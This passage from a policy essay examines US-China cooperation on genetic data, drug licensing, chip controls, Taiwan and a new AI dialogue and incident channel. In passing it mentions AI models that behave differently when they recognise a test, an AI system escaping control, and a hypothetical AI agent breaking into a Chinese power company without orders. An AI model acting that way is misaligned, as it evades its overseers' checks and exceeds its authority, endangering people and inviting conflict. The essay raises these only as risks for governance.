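China has its own limits on sharing genetic material and data. Under regulations in force since 2019, foreign organisations may not collect Chinese genetic samples or send them abroad on their own, but must work with a Chinese partner and obtain official approval or, in some clinical trials, notify the authorities. Under rules from 2023, giving foreigners the genome sequences of more than 500 people can require a security review. A study of the very rare disease described earlier, with 34 American and 140 Chinese patients, would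 fall below both numerical limits, but a study of a more common inherited disorder could easily exceed them.

American restrictions also have motives unrelated to weapons or competition. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned imports from three companies in the BGI group over alleged ties to forced labour in Xinjiang, according to *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026), a press release from the US House Select Committee on the CCP. *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, called human rights a pretext for shutting out competitors and warned of harm to medical research. China's commerce ministry denied that forced labour exists and promised countermeasures. Outsiders cannot easily check the denial, because China tightly restricts independent investigation in Xinjiang.

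### The trade in Chinese drugs

Chinese and foreign drug companies are doing more business with each other even as governments add restrictions. In a typical licensing deal, a Chinese company sells a foreign one the right to develop and market its drug abroad. Such deals were worth about $130 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025, according to the Xinhua article *Out-licensing grows increasingly active* (Dai, 2026).

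The pace of these deals may be slowing. *Value of China's innovative drug out-licensing deals hit new high in H1* (Yan, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry put the first-half total above $100 billion. If that figure is comparable with the nine-month total, the third quarter brought less than $30 billion. The headline of Ya Libnan's *Big Pharma's China deals worth billions* (2026) forecasts more than $250 billion for the year, which would require about $120 billion in the last three months.

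These totals also count money that buyers may never pay. In October, the Swiss company Novartis agreed to pay up to $7.8 billion for a Chinese treatment for autoimmune disease. It will pay only $575 million upfront, about 7% of the total, and the rest depends on the drug's progress. If the same share applied to every deal, the $130 billion would include less than $10 billion in guaranteed payments. Even so, AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb have each allocated more than $16 billion to work with Chinese drug makers since the start of 2025, according to Fidler (2025), in *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech. Track the licensing deals here*.

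Western and Chinese drug companies each have something the other lacks. Western companies need new drugs because they will lose patents on some of their best-selling ones in the early 2030s. Chinese companies have promising drugs but are still weak at developing and selling them worldwide, according to experts quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese Innovative Drugs’ Int’l Growth, Marketing Still Need Progress* (2026). Licensing between them is lopsided. Chinese companies will probably sign deals worth just over $2 billion for foreign drugs this year, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Drugmakers' Potential In-Licensing Deals to Likely Double to Over USD2 Billion* (2026).

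Patients in China benefit from international drug development in other ways. The makers of a new tablet to prevent repeat strokes applied for approval in China, the United States and the European Union at the same time. Chinese regulators approved it first, within six months, Dai reports.

The licensing boom shows that the shared interest in medicine can persist despite a great deal of political hostility. But the companies needed no agreement between Washington and Beijing, so the boom isn't evidence that the two governments can cooperate.

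The trade's success has also made it a political target. In November 2026, the House committee published a report on America's "dangerous dependence" on China for medicines. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026) quotes Jason Kelly, the head of the American company Ginkgo Bioworks, who endorsed the report's proposals and warned that the United States might try to rebuild its industry "when it's too late in a conflict". Many of the endorsements came from biotechnology executives and investors, who could gain from limits on Chinese competitors.

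The fear of depending on China is more convincing for imported pills than for licences, because a company that licenses a drug usually also gets the knowledge to make it and can then produce it outside China. But licences help pay for Chinese laboratories, and American companies that buy drugs from China may do less research at home. These worries are about relative gains, and they can persist even if every drug traded is harmless.

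The US government has so far been more lenient towards licensing deals than towards investment. The Treasury's proposal covers share purchases, joint ventures and some loans, but doesn't mention licensing. In August, a Republican and a Democrat introduced a Senate bill that could change this, according to Bergeson's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”* (2026). KVIA's *If Congress starts reviewing licensing deals, diligence gets a documentation problem* (2026) explains that the bill would bring licences under national security review. The trade is becoming part of the rivalry, although American officials still hesitate to block the deals that most directly bring new drugs to American patients.

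### Sharing research on AI safety

Rivals can also share ways of making AI itself safer, as they have done with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had these locks, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which AI safety work has similar advantages.

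They considered four risks of joint research. It might make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It might expose secrets, since studying how AI could attack a power grid requires detailed knowledge of the grid. It might also let a rival plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw to exploit later. Safety and capability can be hard to separate. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and more useful.

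Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of work and judged two, evaluation and infrastructure, harder to share. Evaluation means testing what models can do, and a good testing method can also make a model more capable. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Tests of cyberattack skills may also expose secrets, though tests for false or biased answers generally don't. With shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, a rival could use the computers for something harmful or tamper with the shared software.

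Common protocols are easier. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and how companies should report one. They would mostly be writing down what both already know. The main danger is that one government might shape the standards to favour its own companies.

The remaining area is verification, which means checking a developer's or government's claims about its AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Developing verification methods need not make AI more capable, and both sides are more likely to trust a method they developed together. However, inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and a dishonest partner might build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

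These rankings are expert judgements, and all 22 authors worked at institutions in North America or Europe. Chinese officials might consider different information sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues also compared only the risks of each area, so the safest work to share may not be the most valuable.

Verification research could be valuable because it addresses the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified. If a state could prove how it had used its chips without revealing its models, it would have less to fear from inspections. This might make AI easier to control, much as rockets became easier to control once missiles moved into silos. But in 2025 methods for checking chips were still at an early stage, and they would have to withstand tampering by the government being inspected.

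## Can talks on AI survive disputes over Taiwan and chips?

Joint work on AI safety depends on officials talking to each other, and a dispute over something else can end those talks. In August 2022, China stopped discussing climate change with the United States because an American politician had visited Taiwan. The two governments have since begun to talk about AI, but they still disagree about Taiwan, and their dispute over computer chips has grown.

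### Linkage and compartmentalisation

Linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on what happens on another. Compartmentalisation means keeping the issues separate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they worked together against smallpox during the Vietnam War.

Linkage can make a deal possible. In 1979, the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained how two proposals that would each leave one side worse off can benefit both when combined. Suppose that joint rules for testing AI would benefit the United States by 5 points and harm China by 2, and that looser chip controls would benefit China by 6 points and harm the United States by 3. China would reject the first proposal and the United States would reject the second, but the two together would benefit the United States by 2 points and China by 4.

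A government can also use linkage as a threat. Suppose a channel for reporting AI accidents is worth 4 points to each country, and China threatens to close it if the United States sells weapons to Taiwan. If the sale is worth 3 points to Washington and Washington believes the threat, the threat works. If the sale is worth 6, Washington goes ahead and both countries may lose the channel. Washington also has a reason to doubt the threat, since China would lose 4 points by closing the channel and wouldn't reverse the sale. China might still close it to discourage the next sale.

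The threat is easier to believe if the channel is worth only 1 point to China. A government therefore gets the most leverage from a shared good when it needs it less than its rival does.

Keeping AI talks separate from other disputes protects cooperation from such threats, but both governments have to accept the separation, and either can link two issues on its own. Separation also rules out useful trades like the one above.

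Both kinds of linkage appeared during the Cold War. Henry Kissinger, who directed American foreign policy for much of the 1970s, hoped to reward Soviet restraint abroad with trade and arms agreements. In 1974, Congress went further and denied Soviet goods normal tariffs unless the Soviet Union let people emigrate. Most of those seeking to leave were Jews. The Soviet government rejected its trade agreement with the United States the following January, and Jewish emigration stayed well below its 1973 level for several years. But both countries badly wanted limits on missiles, and they kept negotiating them.

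### An island and its factories

Taiwan has about 23 million people and its own elected government. The People's Republic of China has never governed the island but claims it as Chinese territory, and a 2005 Chinese law authorises force to prevent its independence. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called Taiwan "China's internal affair" and warned that if China and the United States handled it badly, their whole relationship would be "in great jeopardy", according to his ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi* (2026). Wang was linking Taiwan to every other issue between the two countries, including, by implication, AI.

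American policy on Taiwan is deliberately vague. Since 1979, the United States has recognised the government in Beijing as the only legal government of China. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but has never endorsed it. A 1979 American law commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons but leaves open whether American forces would fight for the island.

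Some Americans want to keep Taiwan out of any bargain with China. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* urged Donald Trump to base arms sales on Taiwan's needs and American law rather than use them as leverage with Beijing. This concern is reasonable, because if American officials traded arms sales for Chinese cooperation on AI safety, Taiwan would lose weapons under an agreement it had no part in negotiating.

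Taiwan is also a technological prize, because its factories make most of the world's best chips. A 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and South Korea had the other 8%. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes the AI chips that Nvidia designs, has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. But the Taiwanese government keeps TSMC's newest manufacturing methods on the island, according to Feifei Hung, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

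Invading Taiwan would probably not give China a working chip industry. TSMC's factories need machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, constant deliveries of chemicals and spare parts, and thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. But war or a blockade could cut American companies off from the chips their lead in AI depends on, so a territorial dispute could decide which country is ahead in AI.

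Taiwan's chip factories may help to keep the peace, since both powers would suffer if production stopped. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the think tank CSIS argued in the same forum that Trump could not reduce American support for Taiwan without endangering American ambitions in AI. This protection may weaken if either China or the United States learns to make its own advanced chips. American chip controls could also weaken it, because China would lose less from the destruction of the factories if it already couldn't buy their best chips. But China also imports huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips, and a war would harm it far more than a shortage of electronics would.

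### How the chip controls work

American export controls cover chips, the machines that make chips, and now some rented computing power. The main rules, which the Biden administration introduced in October 2022, barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment needed to produce them. The rules also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because TSMC relies on American machines and software. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 the administration banned many of those too.

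Trump has gone back and forth on selling chips to China. In April 2025 his administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules, then allowed them again a few months later. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The chips then met resistance in Beijing. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, described a split between Chinese security officials, who don't want to depend on American technology, and AI companies that need more computing power. Powers-Riggs added that the H200 would also tie Chinese AI to factories in Taiwan, which Beijing might find harder to accept than dependence on Nvidia.

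Limits on chip sales to China don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A company in Shanghai can, for example, train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent to Chinese customers. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the United States had curtailed remote access, that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few H200s, AsiaOne reported.

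Supporters of the controls want to preserve the American lead and keep the best chips out of Chinese weapons research. The evidence on the first aim is mixed. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with about 15% earlier in the year. But the Chinese models might already be ahead without the controls. Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, both of which are limited by a shortage of chips.

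China can apply pressure too, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October that year and agreed to a one-year truce. Paul Triolo, also writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks using supply chains as weapons has become a dead end for both countries. Each new control invites retaliation, and private firms and allies suffer too. Mutual vulnerability gives both governments a reason to keep talking, though it hasn't ended the restrictions.

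### The oasis in the desert

Climate change has been the clearest test of compartmentalisation so far. Joe Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, wanted to keep the subject apart from disputes over trade, human rights and the origins of Covid-19. Chinese officials believed the subjects should be linked, Reuters reported in *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (2021). The Asia Society noted that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had dismissed early on the idea of separating them.

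When Kerry visited China in September 2021, Wang Yi told him by video link that Americans saw joint climate work as an "oasis", but that "surrounding the oasis is a desert" and the desert could soon swallow it. Another senior official, Yang Jiechi, urged the United States to "correct wrongdoings" and repair the wider relationship, DW reported.

Two months later, at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, the United States and China still issued a joint declaration promising more action in the 2020s. Then, on 2 August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, flew to Taiwan. China held large military exercises around the island, and on 5 August it announced eight further measures. It suspended climate talks and cooperation against drugs and other crime, and cancelled three sets of military talks: calls between regional commanders, annual talks on defence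 policy, and meetings about safety at sea.

Biden and Xi agreed to restart the climate talks when they met in Bali that November. The military talks took much longer to recover. The annual defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, and the regional commanders did not speak until September of that year.

Losing the climate talks probably did little direct harm, because each country could keep cutting emissions by itself. China installed about 87 gigawatts of solar power in 2022 and about 217 gigawatts in 2023, for its own economic reasons. The military channels were harder to replace because they require both sides to take part. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

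Some kinds of AI cooperation also depend more than others on contact between the two governments. Laboratories in both countries would keep looking for cures even if the governments stopped talking. But a warning that an AI system has escaped control is useless unless someone in the other country receives it.

### From San Francisco to Lima

According to Fudan University's analysis, Biden and Xi agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI and to restore military communication when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The United States had tightened its chip controls four weeks earlier.

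American and Chinese officials held the first session of their AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued separate accounts and no joint statement. That same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including a 100% tariff on electric cars. The delegations left without setting a date for a second session.

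At the United Nations, the two countries found it easier to support each other. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, each proposed by one of the countries and co-sponsored by the other. The American resolution, adopted in March, was on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and had more than 120 co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, was on helping poorer countries build their skills and infrastructure for AI.

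The resolutions mention many of AI's benefits, including better health and education. They exclude military AI and, as General Assembly resolutions, are not binding. Washington and Beijing could support them without giving up any chips or slowing any laboratory's work. But the resolutions show that the two governments could agree in public on what benefits AI should bring, even in an election year when both American parties were promising to be tough on China.

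In the same month as the Chinese resolution, China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and the spread of weapons, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet when Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. About two weeks later, the United States put new limits on exports of chipmaking equipment and advanced memory and restricted sales to 140 more entities, most of them Chinese. China responded within a day by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

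The nuclear statement addressed a danger that both leaders took seriously, and it required them to give up almost nothing, since neither country was known to be planning to let a computer decide on nuclear war. But the suspension in July had halted the meetings where experts might have worked out what human control required, including whether a president could rely on an AI system's warning of an attack.

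### Three meetings in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. Neither government seems to have regarded this as a main achievement. Wang Yi did not mention AI in his long briefing after the summit, and the White House left it out of its list of results, *Fact Sheet* (2026). Bessent did speak about the dialogue, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed it four days after the visit in answer to a question.

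The disputes that spring were serious. The White House had accused Chinese organisations of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale". China had blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent business with Chinese founders, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

Lee thinks Anthropic's new Mythos model helped bring the governments together. Anthropic had released it to only a limited group because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or an excuse to keep the model from them. Then they began to worry that American companies could have such tools while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. This made the channel more valuable to China, and so made a Chinese threat to close it less believable.

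On 20 September, officials discussed AI during trade talks in New York between Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the Geneva session held under Biden more than two years earlier.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the most definite agreement so far. The two countries established an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also extended the trade truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and handling crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted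 to preserve American leadership.

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The American and Soviet governments had defined their link more fully, signing a memorandum in 1963 that specified the teleprinters, the cable route and a backup radio link. By 17 November 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had told the public who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

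Chinese negotiators apparently wanted the next session to settle some of this. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described their plans in *What Will the November China-US AI Dialogue Discuss?* (2026). The two sides would first try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. China also wanted more countries to have a say. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that his state could test cooperation before the slower federal government did.

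Bessent described a similar but softer agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In these remarks he did not mention penalties for failing to report.

The week of the Shenzhen summit began badly. On 16 November the new chip restrictions came out, and reporters in Beijing asked about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. China News Service reported that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, objected to "closed and exclusive" circles but said the two sides were still in contact about the leaders' meeting. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned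 over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and Trump's cabinet was divided over how to handle advanced American chips reaching China.

Trump and Xi had a friendly, hour-long meeting on 19 November anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Vladimir Putin joined them for a separate meeting, where the three leaders reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (Scripps News, 2026).

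The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip and said that it had "nothing to do with competition", a clear statement of compartmentalisation. But Trump had told the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any robust regulation of AI. His administration was apparently willing to promise restraint in the military use of AI, but not to accept rules for American companies.

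### The missing session and the next summit

The session planned for November may not have taken place. On 24 November, Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that it was still due that month, and no public report of it seems to have appeared by 5 December. The two governments could have met quietly or could count the discussions in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. A short delay would not mean much by itself, since officials often miss such dates, but a long one would repeat what happened after the first meeting in Geneva, when no second meeting took place for more than two years.

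Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda, and that sources saw it mainly as a setting for the two leaders. Trump and Xi still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide what follows the trade truce, which ends on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced a specific plan for AI in Miami. Agreeing on a date for the next session of the AI dialogue and a list of incidents to report would be a modest result, but more than the dialogue has produced so far.

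### What the two governments have promised

The two countries have mostly agreed about dangers when they negotiated with each other, and about benefits at the United Nations.

| Agreement | Main subject | How the governments recorded it | Means of checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva talks, May 2024** | Dangers | Separate accounts | None needed |
| **American UN resolution, March 2024** | Benefits and safety | Text adopted by the General Assembly | None |
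| **Chinese UN resolution, July 2024** | Benefits | Text adopted by the General Assembly | None |
| **Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024** | Danger | Both governments' accounts | None |
| **AI dialogue, September 2026** | Dangers and benefits | Almost identical statements | Whether officials meet |
| **Incident channel, September 2026** | Dangers | Almost identical statements | Whether alerts arrive |
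| **Humans in military decisions, November 2026** | Danger | Bessent's account in an interview | None |

This division makes sense, because it takes two governments to prevent a false alarm from starting a war. The new dialogue is also supposed to cover benefits, but the topics that Bessent and the Chinese negotiators described were almost all about risk. The leaders' plans for more exchanges on public health, which Wang announced in May, are separate from the talks on AI.

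None of these agreements is a treaty, and none includes inspections or penalties. The incident channel may be useful without them. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without anyone ordering it to, China might mistake this for an attack and retaliate, so the United States would have good reason to explain quickly. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. China would believe the explanation only if the United States also shared something it would rather keep secret, such as records showing what the agent had done. A government may also stay silent if it hopes nobody will trace the accident back to it.

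The promise about military decisions is much harder to check. An outsider cannot see whether an officer studied a target for ten minutes or approved a computer's choice in two seconds. The wording is also uncertain, because Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and once of major operations. The broader version seems to rule out ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which both navies use, so the narrower one is probably closer to what the leaders meant. Even the narrower version leaves open whether a large cyberattack counts as a major operation. A Pentagon directive from 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows a good deal of autonomy.

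How reliable each item is also depends on how the governments reported it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which differ in only two ways that matter. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", although both meant AI in general, and the Americans promised the next exchange "by" November where the Chinese promised it "in" November. Such close agreement suggests that officials negotiated the wording. Bessent's account of the military understanding is less well supported, since he described a conversation rather than an agreed text and had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. The 2024 nuclear statement is better supported because both governments published it.

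The two governments' accounts of the wider relationship differ more. After the May summit, both said they wanted "constructive" relations of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares what they meant. The White House stressed trade deals and left Taiwan out of its account. Chinese officials wanted the United States to respect China's core interests, above all Taiwan, and to stop defining the relationship mainly by competition. Washington might therefore consider a new arms sale to Taiwan compatible with the agreement, while Beijing might consider it a breach.

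### Stopped or only limited?

Disputes over chips have not stopped the AI talks, but they seem to have limited what the two sides can discuss. The United States tightened its chip controls shortly before the San Francisco summit, shortly after the Lima summit and three days before the Shenzhen summit. China protested or retaliated, but Xi still went ahead with the meetings. Liu notes that the new Board of Trade, which handles trade in non-sensitive goods, excludes AI, advanced chips, export controls and Taiwan. Keeping these subjects separate has protected the talks, but it also means that nobody on the board can offer chips in exchange for safety rules.

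Chips are harder to separate from AI than Taiwan was from the climate, because computing power determines how fast each country can develop AI. Any agreement to limit dangerous models would eventually have to address chips.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at a Brookings event in October, expected something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested that technical experts exchange methods for detecting a loss of control, or for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting by sharing limited information about incidents, including public information, and adding to it later. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. China Daily,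 a state newspaper, reported all three views. The main advantage of such small steps is that a dispute over chips gives neither side much reason to abandon them.

Taiwan poses a larger threat to the talks. In December 2025, the United States approved about $11 billion in weapons for the island, and China responded with large military exercises. Trump and Xi still agreed to start the AI dialogue five months later, which suggests that their governments can recover from such a dispute fairly quickly. But no comparable dispute has occurred since the dialogue began. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) described an American freeze on new export controls, arms sales to Taiwan and other competitive measures, and warned that ending the freeze could upset the calm between the two countries. The chip restrictions of November broke one part of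 the freeze and the talks seem to have survived, but the effect of a large arms sale is still unknown.

The dialogue also depends heavily on a few people. Bessent and He lead the trade talks and have also handled AI, so a collapse of the trade truce in January could interrupt both sets of talks. Trump meant to reassure when he remarked that the two leaders are in charge, but Xi might hear a warning about Trump's successor. A permanent staff and a regular schedule would make the talks less dependent on personal relationships. ABC News reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the new working groups and military contacts as an attempt to reduce that dependence.

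The incident channel would be most valuable during a crisis over Taiwan, when officials might easily mistake a runaway AI agent in a military network for the first move of a war. But China has cut off communication in past crises of this kind. The two governments could agree in advance to keep the channel open whatever else they suspended, and test it every day, as the Americans and Soviets tested their hotline. China would lose one way of showing its anger but keep many others, and it would be less likely to end up in a war that neither country had chosen.

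## Could a bargain to share AI's benefits hold between rivals?

A country with better technology can offer to share it in return for restraint. The United States did this with nuclear energy in the 1950s, and several proposals for AI follow the same pattern. Under what researchers call benefit sharing, the leading states would give others access to AI systems, computing power or what these produce, usually on condition that they accept common rules.

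### Reactors in return for restraint

The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953. The test released about 25 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and led Washington to devise a policy called Atoms for Peace, according to Sokolski (2024) in *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*. That December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers put some of their uranium into an international bank, which would supply other countries for electricity, farming and medicine. The bank was never created, according to *The Nuclear Power Bargain* in Issues in Science and Technology. Instead, the United States made separate agreements with dozens of countries, supplying research reactors, fuel and training in return for a promise of peaceful use.

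The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned these promises into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all members to exchanging equipment, materials and knowledge. The five states that already had the bomb promised to negotiate towards disarmament. IAEA inspectors measured nuclear material, put seals on containers and installed cameras, but mostly at sites that governments had declared. They discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

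India's 1974 nuclear test had exposed a different weakness. Canada had agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in the test, which their government described as peaceful. India had never signed the NPT, so it hadn't violated the treaty. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor, the plutonium and the trained scientists. The main suppliers then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from the most important of those rules, which allowed India to take part in nuclear trade while keeping its weapons.

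The nuclear bargain still helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President John Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today. Access to reactors was one reason among several, since American and Soviet protection and pressure also kept allies from building bombs. But the NPT was mainly a bargain between strong states and weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and neither gave up any of its own in exchange for reactors. The treaty is a better guide to how the United States and China might treat Brazil or Nigeria than to how they might treat each other.

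### A coalition of democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei compared his plan with Atoms for Peace. He proposed that democracies form a coalition, secure the supply of chips and gain a clear lead in AI while denying key resources to their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, its isolated adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same terms.

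*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) made the terms more specific. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, coordinate the approval of new medicines and defend one another. They would keep authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would enforce these terms by withholding chips from countries outside it.

Indonesia might find a democratic coalition's offer to share AI's benefits attractive. For China's leaders, joining would mean giving up tools they use to stay in power and accepting that democracies will lead. They would probably join only if the coalition's lead looked unbeatable, and until then the plan gives them a strong reason to catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, said that it already withholds its products from companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are from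 restricted countries such as China.

### Shared laboratories and shared satellites

Other proposals would have states build AI together. The campaign for a *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* takes CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, as one of its models. CERN's members pay for machines that none could easily afford alone, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN needs little enforcement because its members give up only money. A CERN for AI could produce medical discoveries on the same terms, but it would not stop a member from racing to develop AI at home.

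Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, came closer to a bargain. Governments bought shares in a common communications network, received votes in proportion to their investment, and had to consult Intelsat before setting up competing international systems. The United States began with about 61% of the shares and accepted a smaller share as others joined. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested in 2025 that Intelsat could be a model for governing human-level AI. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own network, so Intelsat is evidence only that a leader will share with friends and neutral states.

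The campaign's other model is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The campaign claims that the plan nearly succeeded, but this overstates how close it came. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working, the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed before that, and neither gave way. Rivals would face a similar problem in deciding where to put a joint AI laboratory. *5 Plan A scenarios*, which compares several ways of controlling AI, notes that a single site would be easy to monitor but that physical control of it would be very valuable.

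### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes advanced chips the main reward. He describes four institutions that could grow out of existing rules:

- National regulators would assess the largest training runs before they began, and might eventually have to approve them.
- An international AI agency would check that these regulators met common standards. Like the IAEA, it would also promote access to the technology.
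- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed those checks could import the most advanced chips.
- The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the most powerful training runs together.

Exporting governments could enforce this fairly well because few companies make the necessary equipment. According to Belfield, each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The incentive would weaken if China learned to make chips as good as the imported ones, or if developers found ways to build powerful AI with far less computing power. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of the joint project, so China would negotiate with an alliance that had already built what it wanted.

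### Agreements led by both powers

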